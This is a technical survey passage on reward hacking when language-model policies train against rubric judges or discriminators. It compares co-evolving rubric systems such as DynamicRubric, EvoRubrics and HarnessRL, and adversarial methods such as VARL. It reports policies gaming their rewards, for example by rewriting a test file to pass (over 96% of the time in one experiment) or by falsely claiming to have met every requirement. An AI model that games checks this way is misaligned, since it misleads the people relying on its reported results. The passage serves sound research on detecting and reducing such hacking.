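An attack loop repairs a judge that overrates bad responses, but training can also stall because the responses have become good. Once every response to a prompt meets every criterion in the rubric, they all get the same score and the policy can't learn from them. In 2026, several teams responded by training the rubric generator alongside the policy, so that the criteria would change as the responses improved. They compared their systems on benchmarks rather than against a gold reward. The results are good evidence on whether the policies improved, but weaker evidence on whether they stopped reward hacking.

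### When every response passes

*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, which introduces a system called RACE, measures how often all the responses to a prompt receive the same score. One 8-billion-parameter model served as both policy and rubric generator, and the two roles were trained in alternating phases of fixed length. On a fixed set of 100 prompts, all the responses tied on 32% of prompts at step 200, on 27% to 29% from step 400 to step 800, and on 44% at step 1,000, so updating the rubric generator on a fixed schedule did not prevent ties.

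The reward differences that remain can be misleading. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), who built HarnessRL, first trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on fixed rubrics for medicine, science, writing, role-play and instruction following. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, then compared the responses in pairs without seeing the rubrics. By the end of training, the reward matched Claude Sonnet 5's ranking on only 38.4% of pairs. It tied on 27.6% and gave a spurious difference on the other 34.0%. In more than half of those spurious cases, it scored the response that Claude Sonnet 5 had ranked lower above the other.

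Near-ties make shortcuts more valuable because GRPO's rescaling turns even a tiny score difference into a full-sized advantage. If four responses all meet the substantive criteria, but one gets credit from the criterion checker for an extra item by claiming to have covered every requirement, that claim creates the only score difference in the group.

### The score gap as the training signal

*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), by researchers at Tsinghua University and Tencent's WeChat, starts from a short derivation. Take K responses to one prompt. Let α_i be the share of the policy's probability that falls on response i, counting only these K, and let E_i be its score. The average score is

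J = Σ α_i E_i

Now move a small amount of probability ε from response j to response i. J changes by

ε (E_i − E_j)

Moving probability from a lower-scored response to a higher-scored one raises J by the score gap times the probability moved. Moving one percentage point from a response scored 0.6 to one scored 0.9 raises J by 0.003, while moving it between two responses scored 0.8 leaves J unchanged. Any small change to the policy on these K responses is a combination of such moves, so the score gaps determine which changes training favors.

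When the judge ranks the responses in the wrong order, the same equation pushes the policy toward the worse one just as hard. The argument also applies only partly to GRPO, because its rescaling cancels the overall size of the gaps. In practice, the policy update depends on whether the responses tie, how they rank and how they are spaced relative to each other.

The team also argues that the rubric generator should see the responses before it writes the criteria. A generator that sees them can ignore them, so the best such generator is at least as good as the best one that sees only the prompt. This holds for the best possible generators, but training may not produce one. When the team showed two ordinary reward models the whole group of responses, the models' accuracy rose on some benchmarks and fell on others.

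### Rewarding separation, then fixing its direction

Each round of DynamicRubric has two stages. In the first, the policy stays fixed and writes eight responses to each prompt. The generator reads them and writes a list of yes-or-no criteria with weights from 1 to 5. A frozen criterion checker applies every criterion to every response, and a response's score is its weighted share of yes verdicts. The generator trains on two rewards computed from these verdicts. In the second stage, the generator stays fixed and the policy trains on the scores with GRPO.

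The first of the generator's rewards is for telling the responses apart:

R_disc = Σ w_m p_m (1 − p_m) / Σ w_m

Here w_m is the weight of criterion m, and p_m is the share of the eight responses that meet it. A criterion scores 0 if all or none of the responses meet it, 0.11 if only one does, and the maximum, 0.25, if four do.

This reward needs no labels, but it doesn't depend on the direction of the ranking. If the checker's verdicts all flipped between yes and no, p_m would become 1 − p_m and the product would stay the same, so the generator would receive the same reward for the reverse ranking. A criterion that demands a long answer therefore gets the same reward as one that demands a short answer, provided each splits the group evenly.

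To fix the direction, the team uses an anchor, a public dataset called Nectar with seven ranked answers to each prompt. The checker applies the criteria that the generator wrote for the policy's responses to these seven answers as well, and the generator receives

R_anchor = Σ log σ(S_i − S_j) / ((j − i) × 2^(i−1)), summed over all pairs with i < j

S_i is the score of the answer ranked i-th, and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula. Before weighting, a pair contributes −0.69 if the two answers tie, −0.31 if the better one scores 1 and the worse one 0, and −1.31 if those scores are reversed. The denominator gives the most weight to pairs near the top of the ranking, so ordering first and second place correctly counts 32 times as much as ordering sixth and seventh correctly.

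The generator never sees the anchor answers when writing criteria, so it can't fit the criteria to their quirks. However, the method assumes that criteria which rank the anchor answers correctly also rank the current policy's responses correctly. The team proves that raising the two rewards together raises a lower bound on the average gap in the right direction, but the proof relies on this assumption. The assumption is easy to satisfy if the bound includes a large negative constant, but the bound then guarantees little. As the policy's responses become less like the anchor answers, whether the assumption holds depends on how well the generator generalizes.

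### How DynamicRubric's policies performed

The team trained 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policies against several judges and tested the policies on four benchmarks of open-ended writing and conversation. Another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored the responses.

| Judge during training | AlpacaEval2 | ArenaHard v2.0 | WildBench | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 38.5 | 9.0 | 16.4 | 57.8 |
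| 27-billion-parameter reward model | 50.6 | 15.3 | 22.3 | 60.2 |
| 70-billion-parameter reward model | 35.2 | 10.3 | 17.5 | 56.2 |
| Fixed rubrics from a 235-billion-parameter model | 58.5 | 15.7 | 25.2 | 61.6 |
| DynamicRubric, 8-billion-parameter generator | 67.1 | 21.0 | 30.7 | 64.3 |

DynamicRubric's policy came first on all four benchmarks. It also beat an untrained Qwen3 model four times its size, by 17 points on AlpacaEval2 and by 0.2 to 2.3 points on the other three. In a repeat with Llama-3.1-8B as the base model, training also raised the policy's score on every benchmark, though only from 0.4 to 1.4 on ArenaHard.

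The 70-billion-parameter reward model was more accurate than DynamicRubric's generator on four of six fixed test sets of human or AI preferences, yet the policy trained against it performed about as well after training as before. The frozen judge in *Cooper* also had good accuracy on a fixed test set, but training against it ruined the policy.

The table can't show how much of the gain came from updating the judge, because DynamicRubric's generator differs from the source of the fixed rubrics in three ways. It sees the responses, was trained for the task and adapts to the policy. Two further experiments separate some of these effects.

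In the ablation, the team trained generators with one of the two rewards missing and measured their average accuracy on the six preference benchmarks. Accuracy was 58.1% with the full objective, 56.9% without the anchor reward, and 52.7% without the discriminability reward.

These numbers don't show that the anchor is optional during co-training, because no policy trained against the generator without one. A few criteria that point the wrong way have little effect on accuracy on a fixed test set, but optimization would push a policy to exploit them. Still, the anchor seems to add little to benchmark accuracy, even though the other reward doesn't distinguish good from bad. One reason is that the generator's prompt tells it to frame every criterion so that "yes" means good and to avoid criteria about formatting, so the pretrained model's sense of quality supplies much of the direction. The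 accuracy measure also favors separation, because it counts a tie as an error. The untrained generator scored 36.4% on a benchmark of pairs where guessing would give 50%, so many of its errors must have been ties, and a generator can raise its score simply by breaking them.

The second experiment tested whether the generator needs further training as the policy changes. After one full round of updating both, the team continued training the generator on responses from either the original policy or the updated one. The generator improved more with the updated policy's responses, and got worse on some tests with the original policy's responses. The team then trained the updated policy further against either the first-round or the second-round generator. The second-round generator produced larger gains on all four writing and conversation benchmarks.

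The comparison with a stale generator is the cleanest evidence that updating helps, but it covers only two rounds. The policy still improved against the stale generator, though by less, so the experiment shows that updating speeds up progress, not that it prevents a decline. Wolf and colleagues, who did have a gold reward, found that most of their methods gained little after a third round. Two rounds are too few to tell whether DynamicRubric would level off in the same way.

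### Four answers by four rubrics

*EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) updates the judge at every training step instead of in rounds. The policy and the rubric generator share a base model whose weights stay fixed. Each is an adapter, a small set of extra weights (about 0.5% of the base model's size) that changes the model's behavior.

At each step the policy writes four answers to a medical question and the generator writes four rubrics, each with 9 to 11 criteria. Unlike DynamicRubric's generator, this one sees only the question. A judge, the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2, scores every answer under every rubric, which gives a four-by-four matrix. An answer's reward is the average of its row, so a quirk in one rubric counts for only a quarter of the score. The generator's rewards come partly from the columns. It has four, with equal weights:

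- Discrimination is the standard deviation of a rubric's column. A rubric that gives the four answers 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 earns 0.22, and one that scores them equally earns nothing.
- Diversity is the average distance in meaning between the rubric's criteria, which discourages asking the same thing twice.
- Alignment is the judge's rating, from 0 to 10, of how closely the rubric resembles one that medical experts wrote for the same question.
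- Constructiveness measures whether the rubric helps. The policy revises its answers with the rubric in front of it, and the generator earns the resulting improvement on the expert rubric.

The last two rewards rely on expert rubrics. For questions without one, Ding and colleagues devised a variant with no outside supervision, which drops alignment and measures constructiveness on the generator's own rubric. This makes the reward circular. For example, a criterion that asks for a particular closing phrase would separate answers that happen to include it from those that don't, and the policy could easily add the phrase when asked. Both remaining rewards would therefore favor the criterion even though the phrase is worthless.

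Training used 4,000 questions from HealthBench. The test sets were 1,000 harder questions, a second medical benchmark (RaR-Medicine), and two general benchmarks for conversation and instruction following. The table shows the results for a 4-billion-parameter policy. Reinforcement learning started from a model already trained to imitate answers from DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | HealthBench Hard (% of points) | RaR-Medicine (% of points) | MT-Bench, first turn (1–10) | FollowBench (% fully satisfied) |
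|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of reinforcement learning | 23.8 | 45.7 | 7.50 | 38.8 |
| Fixed expert rubrics | 27.8 | 42.2 | 6.04 | 32.5 |
| EvoRubrics | 36.6 | 60.5 | 7.74 | 53.9 |
| EvoRubrics, no outside supervision | 34.0 | 41.7 | 6.55 | 34.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for comparison | 33.0 | 75.0 | 8.64 | 78.1 |

With the anchor, the policy improved on all four benchmarks, while training on the fixed expert rubrics improved it only on the benchmark closest to the training data. An 8-billion-parameter version again beat training on the fixed rubrics on all four, though its score on the conversation benchmark fell from 7.96 to 7.48.

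Without outside supervision, the policy kept most of its gain on HealthBench but scored lower on every other benchmark. Ding and colleagues interpret the HealthBench result as a sign that co-evolution alone provides a rich enough training signal. The lower scores elsewhere suggest that it taught the policy something narrower, such as how to satisfy a HealthBench-style checklist. Removing the anchor did little harm in DynamicRubric's ablation, but that ablation tested only the generator. Here a policy trained against the unanchored generator, and its scores fell on benchmarks that neither model was trained on.

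Even the anchored 4-billion-parameter policy beats the far stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash on only one benchmark, HealthBench, which has the same question style and judge as the training. Because DeepSeek-V3.2 scored the answers in both training and evaluation, the HealthBench scores may partly reflect learning to write answers that this particular model scores highly. Ding and colleagues also ran each experiment only once.

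In the ablations, every version with part of the generator's reward removed scored below the full system on HealthBench, at 29% to 34%. A generator that was never trained still produced better policies than the fixed expert rubrics did. Ding and colleagues suggest that rubrics suit the policy better when they come from the same base model. Another possible reason is that an untrained generator still writes four new rubrics each time, so the policy cannot learn to satisfy one fixed list.

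They also tested the trained generator as a judge on 1,147 pairs of responses with human preferences. It agreed with people on 51.9% of pairs, up from 48.9% for the untrained 4-billion-parameter model. Guessing would give 50%, with a standard error of about 1.5 points on this many pairs. The generator evidently learned to write useful training criteria for medical questions without becoming a good general judge.

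### Other ways to keep the criteria informative

*EvoRubric* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a different system with nearly the same name, uses one set of weights for both roles. The model writes eight responses to a question, reads them, and writes four sets of additional criteria. A frozen copy of the starting model then rejects criteria that are wrong, unsupported or redundant. The model earns reward for criteria that pass this check, for criteria that separate the responses, and for sets that rank the responses as the other three sets do. The system keeps up to ten useful past criteria per question for reuse, and always counts a fixed base rubric toward the score.

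Agreement among four rubrics from one model can't correct a bias they all inherit from it, and Guan and colleagues note that consensus does not establish correctness. The validity check mattered more in their audit. Three annotators with medical experience read the criteria stored for 20 questions and found 5% of them invalid, against 39% when the system ran without the check. Without it, the policy also scored below the untrained model on one medical benchmark. With the full system, the 8-billion-parameter policy averaged 56.3 over five benchmarks and three random seeds, compared with 53.2 for the best alternative and 48.3 before training. But the share of the generator's stored criteria that were valid, distinct and absent from the base rubric fell from 89% to 75% over four passes through the data.

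RACE addresses the tied scores that its team had measured. Responses in a group may get nearly equal scores because they are alike or because the rubric misses their differences. RACE distinguishes these cases by comparing the responses' wording and meaning. It skips both kinds of group when it updates the policy, but saves those where the rubric missed differences to train the rubric generator. Training switches from the policy to the generator when too many groups have uniformly high scores, and back when the generator stops improving.

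RACE trains its rubric generator without an outside reference for quality. For each saved group, it takes the responses the old rubric scored highest and lowest, and rewards the generator for widening the gap between their scores. If the old rubric had the order wrong, a new rubric that corrects it loses reward. If all the scores tied, a fixed rule picks the two responses, and the generator learns to prefer one of them for reasons unrelated to quality. The share of tied groups stayed at 22% to 25% late in training, compared with 44% under fixed alternation. On eight benchmarks with checkable answers, RACE averaged 73.0 and the best fixed-schedule method averaged 71.3. The comparison omits the untrained policy, so it doesn't show how much either method gained from training.

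*Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes CoCA, a system that adjusts the difficulty of each criterion. The policy answers each prompt four times normally and four times with the rubric in view. A language model then makes a criterion stricter if all eight answers meet it and looser if none do, but must keep its original intent and weight. CoCA treats a criterion that the policy meets only with the rubric in view as a skill within reach, and trains the policy to answer without the rubric as it does with it. Averaged over seven benchmarks, an 8-billion-parameter policy scored 50.5 before training, 64.0 with fixed rubrics and 66.4 with CoCA. Rewriting the criteria alone raised the score on HealthBench, where the training questions came from, by 4.4 points and lowered it on another medical benchmark by 1.2.

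During training, HarnessRL can rewrite criteria, give the policy hints, or sample mastered tasks less often. A language model diagnoses each failing criterion and proposes a change, which HarnessRL tests on the current policy before accepting. For example, a replacement for a criterion that rewards a shortcut must lower the scores of the responses that exploited the original.

The HarnessRL experiments also measured the effect of repairing only one part of training. Giving the policy hints about a fixed rubric reduced ties at low scores from 12.0% of pairs to 10.0%, but raised ties at high scores from 15.6% to 17.1%. Rewriting the rubric without giving hints reduced ties at high scores to 13.0% and spurious differences from 34.0% to 29.7%, but raised ties at low scores to 13.3% because the policy could not meet some of the new criteria. HarnessRL with all three kinds of change reduced all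 three failures.

*URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses one 7-billion-parameter model both to answer open-ended prompts and to score those answers, with no separate judge. The same training run includes human preference pairs and problems with checkable answers, which tie the model's scoring to outside information. The finished model scored 85.15 on RewardBench, a test of reward models, compared with 83.55 for the separate reward model it replaced. On AlpacaEval and on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, it also beat a policy trained against that reward model. The AIME gain is weak evidence of how well the model judges, since the training also included checkable reasoning problems.

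### What each system leaves frozen

| System | What training changes | What stays frozen | Anchor | How the team measured success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DynamicRubric | Policy and rubric generator | Criterion checker | Ranked answers | Scores from two outside model judges; checkable tasks |
| EvoRubrics | Two adapters, for policy and generator | Base model and criterion checker | Expert rubrics, or none | Scores from the training judge |
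| EvoRubric | One model in both roles; stored criteria | Criterion checker, validity check, base rubric | Base rubric | Scores from an outside model judge; a small human comparison |
| RACE | One model in both roles | Judge that applies the rubric | None from outside | Checkable tasks; accuracy on preference pairs |
| CoCA | Policy and wording of criteria | Criterion checker, criterion weights | Intent of the original criteria | Scores from the training judge and three others |
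| HarnessRL | Policy, criteria, hints and task sampling | Criterion checker | Some original criteria with fixed wording | Training judge, mostly checkable outside tests, reference ranking |
| URPO | One model as policy and judge | No separate judge | Preference pairs and checkable problems | AlpacaEval, AIME, RewardBench |

In all six rubric systems, the model that checks responses against the criteria never changes. Updating the rubric can add missing criteria, but it can't fix a checker that gives credit too easily. If the checker accepts a vague mention of overcorrection as a warning about it, the policy can exploit that leniency under any rubric that requires such a warning.

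The signals that drive these systems may even hide such an exploit. If one response in a group fools the checker, the criterion separates the responses and the generator earns a discriminability reward. If every response fools the checker, the criterion looks mastered, and the system drops it or moves on to something harder. The verdicts are the same whether the policy has learned to meet a criterion or to fake it. CoCA's stricter wording may catch some fakes by demanding more complete evidence. HarnessRL looks for shortcuts directly, but it uses the checker model to do so.

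Changing the criteria gives some protection against exploits. An exploit that works on only one criterion stops earning reward once that criterion is dropped, so only tricks that work on many criteria, such as confidently claiming to have met every requirement, keep earning reward over a whole run.

DynamicRubric's trained generator wrote better rubrics than the untrained generators with all five checkers tested, including one from another model family. This shows that the criteria don't depend on a particular checker, but it doesn't show what a policy does after thousands of attempts against the same one. The DynamicRubric paper warns that policies may learn to satisfy preferences specific to the checker. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) lists dependence on the evaluator as a general risk of updating rubric and policy together,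 along with feedback loops and drifting criteria.

### What win rates can show

Most of these comparisons use a language model to judge which of two policies gives better answers. A higher win rate shows that the policy improved by that model's judgment, but the policy could still be hacking a good deal. On the curve that Gao and colleagues found, a policy well past the peak in gold reward can still beat its starting point, so showing that hacking had stopped would require measuring true quality repeatedly during training.

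The model that picks the winners may also share the training judge's errors. For example, both may score confident or long answers too highly. In the worked example with substance, length and tone, a second judge that gave tone the same weight as the training judge would not detect the error.

Scoring the same policies again with a different judge tests whether their gains depend on the original judge. When the DynamicRubric team replaced DeepSeek-V4-Flash with GPT-4.1, its policy still came first on all four benchmarks, and its lead over the policy trained on fixed rubrics grew from 8.6 to 13.0 points on AlpacaEval2. Zhang and colleagues re-scored their medical results with three models not used in training, and CoCA kept a lead of 2.7 to 4.0 points over fixed rubrics. These checks make it unlikely that the gains come mainly from quirks of one judge. The attack experiments of Bukharin and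 colleagues support this conclusion, since exploits found on one reward model rarely worked on another. Re-scoring is weaker evidence against errors that language models share. In the same attack experiments, a large language model missed most of the exploits that people confirmed against one reward model.

Tasks with checkable answers can be scored without a model judge. DynamicRubric's policies trained only on open-ended work but also improved at mathematics, science questions and coding. HarnessRL's policy reached 35.4% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 29.3% for a policy trained on fixed rubrics, and it also did better on a program-scored test of instruction following. A policy that had merely learned to flatter its judge would not be expected to improve on these tests. But the tests measure reasoning and knowledge, so they can't detect an essay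 that claims more than it delivers or medical advice that sounds too certain.

In a blind comparison by Guan and colleagues on 50 medical prompts, annotators preferred EvoRubric's answer overall on 21 prompts (42%) and the answer of a policy trained with an external rubric generator on 14 (28%). When the other policy's rubrics came from GPT-4.1, they preferred EvoRubric's answer on 24 prompts (48%) and the other policy's on 19 (38%). Both margins could easily arise by chance. The annotators found EvoRubric's answers more concise and more relevant, but more often judged the competing answers to be more complete.

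HarnessRL's reference ranking comes closest to a gold reward. The system never trains on it, and it agreed with human annotators almost as well as they agreed with each other. It also shows that the reward is hard to interpret when the criteria keep changing. On one task about filter paper, the policy's average reward fell from 100 to 33 between steps 130 and 260, while the reference measure of quality rose slightly, from 58 to 61. The reward fell because the criteria had become harder, so a developer watching only the reward would have seen what looked like a collapse in quality.

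Across all tasks, the reward agreed with the reference ranking on 48.9% of pairs at the end of HarnessRL's training, compared with 38.4% under fixed rubrics. Spurious differences fell from 34.0% of pairs to 27.2%. Adapting the criteria, hints and task sampling together removed about a fifth of the misleading signal over 500 steps, but more than a quarter of all pairs still had a reward difference that did not match quality.

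## Judges trained to tell the policy's work from human work

The rubric systems with an anchor still scored responses against criteria. A simpler design drops the criteria and trains the judge as a classifier, often called a discriminator, to tell the policy's responses from human or expert examples. The policy earns reward when the classifier classifies its responses as human. Nobody has to rate the responses, because the team already knows where each one came from. The bad examples come from the policy itself rather than a separate attacker, so the judge trains on the exploits this policy has found.

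### From generated data to imitated experts

*Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014) introduced the idea as a way to generate realistic data. One network, the generator, turns random noise into samples, and a second estimates the probability that a sample is real. The two take turns training, each against the other's latest version.

Two years later, *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) applied the same game to training a policy from recorded expert examples, with no reward signal and no further access to the expert. The usual approach was to infer the expert's reward function and then train a policy on it, which was slow because many such methods solve a whole reinforcement learning problem at every step. Ho and Ermon instead trained a classifier to tell the expert's actions from the policy's and used its output as the reward. Language models also need the classifier's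 output as a reward, through PPO or GRPO, because a gradient can't pass back through sampled words.

### Why the best classifier ends at one half

Let D(y) be the classifier's estimate of the probability that response y came from the examples. The classifier tries to maximize, and the policy to minimize,

E_data[log D(y)] + E_policy[log(1 − D(y))]

where the first average runs over the examples and the second over the policy's responses. Hold the policy fixed. A single response y contributes

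p_data(y) log D(y) + p_policy(y) log(1 − D(y))

and setting the derivative with respect to D(y) to zero gives p_data/D = p_policy/(1 − D), so the best classifier is

D*(y) = p_data(y) / (p_data(y) + p_policy(y))

Suppose 10% of human stories and 50% of the policy's have an ominous tone. A classifier that looks only at tone, trained on equal numbers of each, gives ominous stories a 0.1/0.6 = 0.17 probability of being human and other stories 0.9/1.4 = 0.64, so training makes the policy write fewer ominous stories. Once their share falls to 10%, the retrained classifier gives both kinds 0.5, and the reward no longer depends on tone.

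*A Mathematical Introduction to Generative Adversarial Nets (GAN)* (2020) proves that, at the solution of the whole game, the policy's distribution equals that of the examples and the classifier outputs one half everywhere. All responses then earn the same reward, so every GRPO advantage is zero and the policy has nothing left to exploit.

By the same formula, the best classifier doesn't reward the policy for improving on the human examples. A response that no human in the collection would write has p_data = 0, so the classifier gives it 0 whether it is terrible or brilliant. The policy is also trained to reproduce the examples' flaws as often as they occur.

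The convergence proof assumes that each player's function can change freely. Real training instead updates the weights of neural networks, and *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) points out that the proof does not apply there. How close training gets to the equilibrium therefore has to be determined by experiment.

### Repeated chords

In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to play chords under a live melody without knowing which notes come next. The main reward came from frozen models that score how well the chords fit the melody, and the policy hacked it by repeating a few safe chords. One musician who played with an earlier system of this kind complained that "it just keeps giving me the same two chords."

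The team added a classifier that took only the chords as input and compared the policy's sequences with a collection of pop and folk songs. The total reward was the sum of the fit score, penalties for breaking simple rules, and a realism reward of −log(1 − D). In the table, harmony is the share of the time the melody note belongs to the current chord, and diversity is roughly the effective number of distinct chord patterns.

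| Training | Harmony | Diversity | Harmony, unfamiliar songs | Diversity, unfamiliar songs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.37 | 29.5 | 0.36 | 16.4 |
| Reinforcement learning without the classifier | 0.48 | 20.8 | 0.45 | 8.0 |
| Reinforcement learning with the classifier | 0.50 | 26.6 | 0.47 | 11.3 |
| Original chords | 0.73 | 27.9 | 0.78 | 11.0 |

The classifier brought diversity most of the way back to the level of the original songs. That gain held over three random seeds, but the gain in harmony on the test songs was about the size of the variation between seeds. Twelve experienced musicians rated the system with the classifier above the earlier system for speed of adaptation and their sense of control. Their ratings don't isolate the classifier's effect, because the earlier system had trained on less data and the musicians never played with a version that lacked only the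 classifier.

Two further runs show the limits of the method. Doubling the weight of the realism reward lowered harmony from 0.50 to 0.46, as the policy followed the melody less closely. When the team removed the rule penalties, the policy began to produce malformed sequences, even though the classifier was still training. This probably happened because the rewards were added together, so a high score elsewhere could offset a low realism score.

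### Multiplying correctness by resemblance

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, multiply the two signals instead. Their method, VARL, gives the policy

reward = (1 if the response passes a checker, otherwise 0) × D

A response that fails the checker earns 0. One that passes earns D, the classifier's estimate of the probability that a human wrote it, so it earns little if it is obviously the model's. Using D instead of the more common log(D/(1 − D)) keeps the reward between 0 and 1. With the best classifier, the logarithmic version averages to minus the KL divergence between the policy and the human examples, which is never positive. Since wrong answers earn 0, a policy that doesn't match the examples would on average lose reward by answering correctly. With D, when the policy matches the examples perfectly, every passing response earns one half, and only the checker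 still guides the policy.

The team tested VARL on three tasks. In the first, a 7-billion-parameter model fixed bugs in Python programs, with 22,000 human fixes as examples. VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, about the same gain as training on the unit tests alone. The policy trained only on tests tended to rewrite whole programs despite instructions not to, while VARL's edits were about as small as human ones.

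In the second task, the policy had to combine numbers to reach a target, such as making 56 from 2, 29 and 54 (54/2 + 29), and return a solution file along with an unchanged test file. The training reward ran the solution against the returned test, so the policy could cheat by rewriting the test. With that reward alone, it cheated more than 96% of the time, and neither of two KL penalties changed this. A rewritten test file keeps most of the original's tokens, so it barely raises the KL divergence. With VARL, the policy cheated 1% of the time, and its true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, close to that of a policy trained on the real test. Cheating did become common around step 30 during training, but then fell to near zero. Damani and colleagues suggest that once cheating was common, the classifier learned to recognize it as the model's work. The Atari agents with online labels went through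 the same cycle of exploit and correction.

Story writing is closest to open-ended work, because the checker was a language model that compared each story with a human one. When a policy was trained on the checker's verdicts alone, more than half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories, and about 30% were overwritten, compared with almost no human stories. VARL kept the mix of stories much closer to the human one. A different, stronger model preferred VARL's stories to human ones 22% of the time, up from 2% before training. The policy trained on the verdicts alone did only marginally better.

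### Keeping the classifier in step

These results depend on a classifier that is neither much weaker nor much stronger than the policy. If the classifier falls behind, the policy exploits it like any stale judge. *GLARE* (Huang, Tan et al., 2026) trained a model to continue real meetings from a partial transcript, using a classifier that ranked the actual continuation against the model's. When the classifier was frozen, the policy hacked it and training collapsed, with the classifier scoring generated continuations above the real ones.

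A classifier that is too strong gives the policy no guidance. If it recognizes every response as the policy's, all of them score near 0, and the scores barely distinguish the responses that came closer to passing as human. Huang and colleagues therefore used a 3-billion-parameter classifier for a 7-billion-parameter policy. Other teams limit when they train the classifier.

| Study | Warm-up | Later classifier updates | Old responses in its training data |
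|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues (music) | One classifier update per five policy updates, for 200 steps | Only when the average realism reward over three policy updates exceeds 1.0 | None |
| Damani and colleagues (VARL) | 20 steps in which only the classifier trains | Only when its accuracy on the newest responses falls below 80% | Half of each batch, drawn from the whole run |
| Ma and colleagues (distillation) | Trains while the policy imitates the examples | Every step | Half of each batch, drawn from the last 16 steps |

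In the music study, a classifier output of one half gives a realism reward of 0.69, so the threshold of 1.0 means that the classifier updates only when it is misclassifying the policy's music as human. After the warm-up, it updated only 27 times in 800 steps.

The last column of the table covers forgetting. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a stronger one. The stronger model was GPT-5 Chat, and the small model could learn only from its text, not its token probabilities. If the small model first makes up facts and then switches to unhelpful refusals, a classifier trained only on the newest responses gradually gets worse at detecting made-up facts, so the small model can go back to making them up. In the worst case, the small model keeps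 cycling through the same styles while the classifier keeps relearning to detect them.

Ma and colleagues keep a replay buffer of 4,096 recent comparisons between the two models' responses and draw half of each classifier batch from it. The policy still trains only on fresh responses. The buffer also steadies the reward, because one unusual batch moves it less. The best score for a response is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the stronger model to its probability among the classifier's negative examples. If the stronger model gives good answers 80% of the time and the newest policy only 20%, good answers lead bad ones by log 16, or 2.77. If the policies in the buffer gave good answers half the time, mixing in their responses cuts the lead to 2.01, but good answers still score higher.

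The team compared this with training on fresh responses only, using two policies, four test sets and three model judges. The pool helped in all 24 comparisons, by 1.0 to 2.0 points on average, on a scale where 50 means parity with the reference answers. In one run the team examined closely, the classifier's accuracy fell below chance once in 748 updates with the pool, compared with six times without it. The gains are modest. A pool that covers 16 steps also can't protect against an exploit that returns after 50.

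Training in the same run stayed far from the equilibrium. With or without the pool, the classifier told the two models apart about 90% of the time on average, where a perfect match would give 50%. The claim that nothing is left to exploit applies at the equilibrium, but in this run the policy could still gain by changing its style.

Keeping older policies' responses in the buffer also changes which behavior the classifier rewards. Suppose 10% of the reference examples cheat, the current policy matches that rate, and the older policies cheated half the time. If the classifier's negative examples come equally from the current and older policies, 30% of them cheat. The classifier then gives a cheating response 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 and an honest one 0.9/1.6 = 0.56, so cheating less than the reference examples still raises the policy's reward. This may explain why the policy in VARL's arithmetic experiment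 ended up cheating 1% of the time, although 10% of its reference examples, which came from OpenAI's o4-mini, contained cheating.

### Learning style instead of quality

A classifier can use any difference between the policy's work and human work to tell them apart. When Damani and colleagues gave their classifier the full text of stories, it relied heavily on length, and the policy's stories swung between long and short. They fixed this by having another model summarize each story's plot, style and tone, then training the classifier on the summaries.

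Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changed the labels instead. They argue that if every expert solution counts as good and every policy solution as bad, the classifier learns to tell the two styles apart. They therefore counted a policy solution as good if its final answer agreed with the expert's, and added expert solutions with deliberate errors to the bad examples, so that both classes contained both styles. The best version of their method beat plain imitation in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark. On grade-school math, one 7-billion-parameter model reached 85.8%, compared with 70.1% for imitation. A version that scored every word of the solution, not just the end, reached only 38.4% on the same test.

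They also warn against using the classifier's accuracy to measure success. Accuracy near 50% is expected at equilibrium, but a confused classifier also scores near 50%, so the figure is informative only if task performance rises at the same time.

### Whether resemblance is the right target

The argument for rewarding resemblance to expert work is that good examples contain more than anyone can write down. Unlike a rubric, a classifier can react to any visible difference from expert work. It can even correct some errors that labelers share. In the worked example with substance, length and tone, refreshing the judge could not remove the labelers' preference for a confident tone. If the experts wrote with a normal level of confidence, a classifier could detect that the policy's answers sounded more certain. Because the standard comes from what experts do instead of what labelers prefer, this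 method helps whenever people do a task better than they judge it.

A policy can learn to make its work look good without making it better. When Damani and colleagues trained the bug-fixing policy on the classifier's reward alone, its edits became small and human-like but no more accurate, because the examples show how small human edits are but not whether they are correct. This is a serious problem for open-ended work, where nothing else checks correctness. A medical answer could have an expert's structure, caution and tone and still recommend the wrong dose. Multiplying the classifier's reward by a learned judge's score, as in the story task, adds some pressure toward quality, but the policy can hack that judge through anything the classifier doesn't examine, such as the sentence-level writing that a summary leaves out.

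The other objection is that human examples may limit how good the policy can become. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) notes that training on demonstrations is limited by their quantity and quality, while trial and error against a reward can exceed human performance. How much this matters depends on where the policy starts. Human evaluators preferred the meeting continuations from Huang and colleagues' policy to the real ones in 28% of comparisons for usefulness and 17% for human-likeness, and VARL's stories won 22% of their comparisons. Policies that far below their examples have a lot to gain from imitation. None of these experiments started with a policy that was already better than its examples, in which case the classifier would penalize the responses that make the policy better.

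## Audits that measure hacking independently

An audit follows one policy through training, whereas benchmark comparisons mostly score finished policies. Researchers save a checkpoint every 20 or 25 steps and compare its training reward with its score on a measure that plays no part in training. The step at which the training reward keeps rising but the independent score stalls or falls shows when the policy began to exploit its judge.

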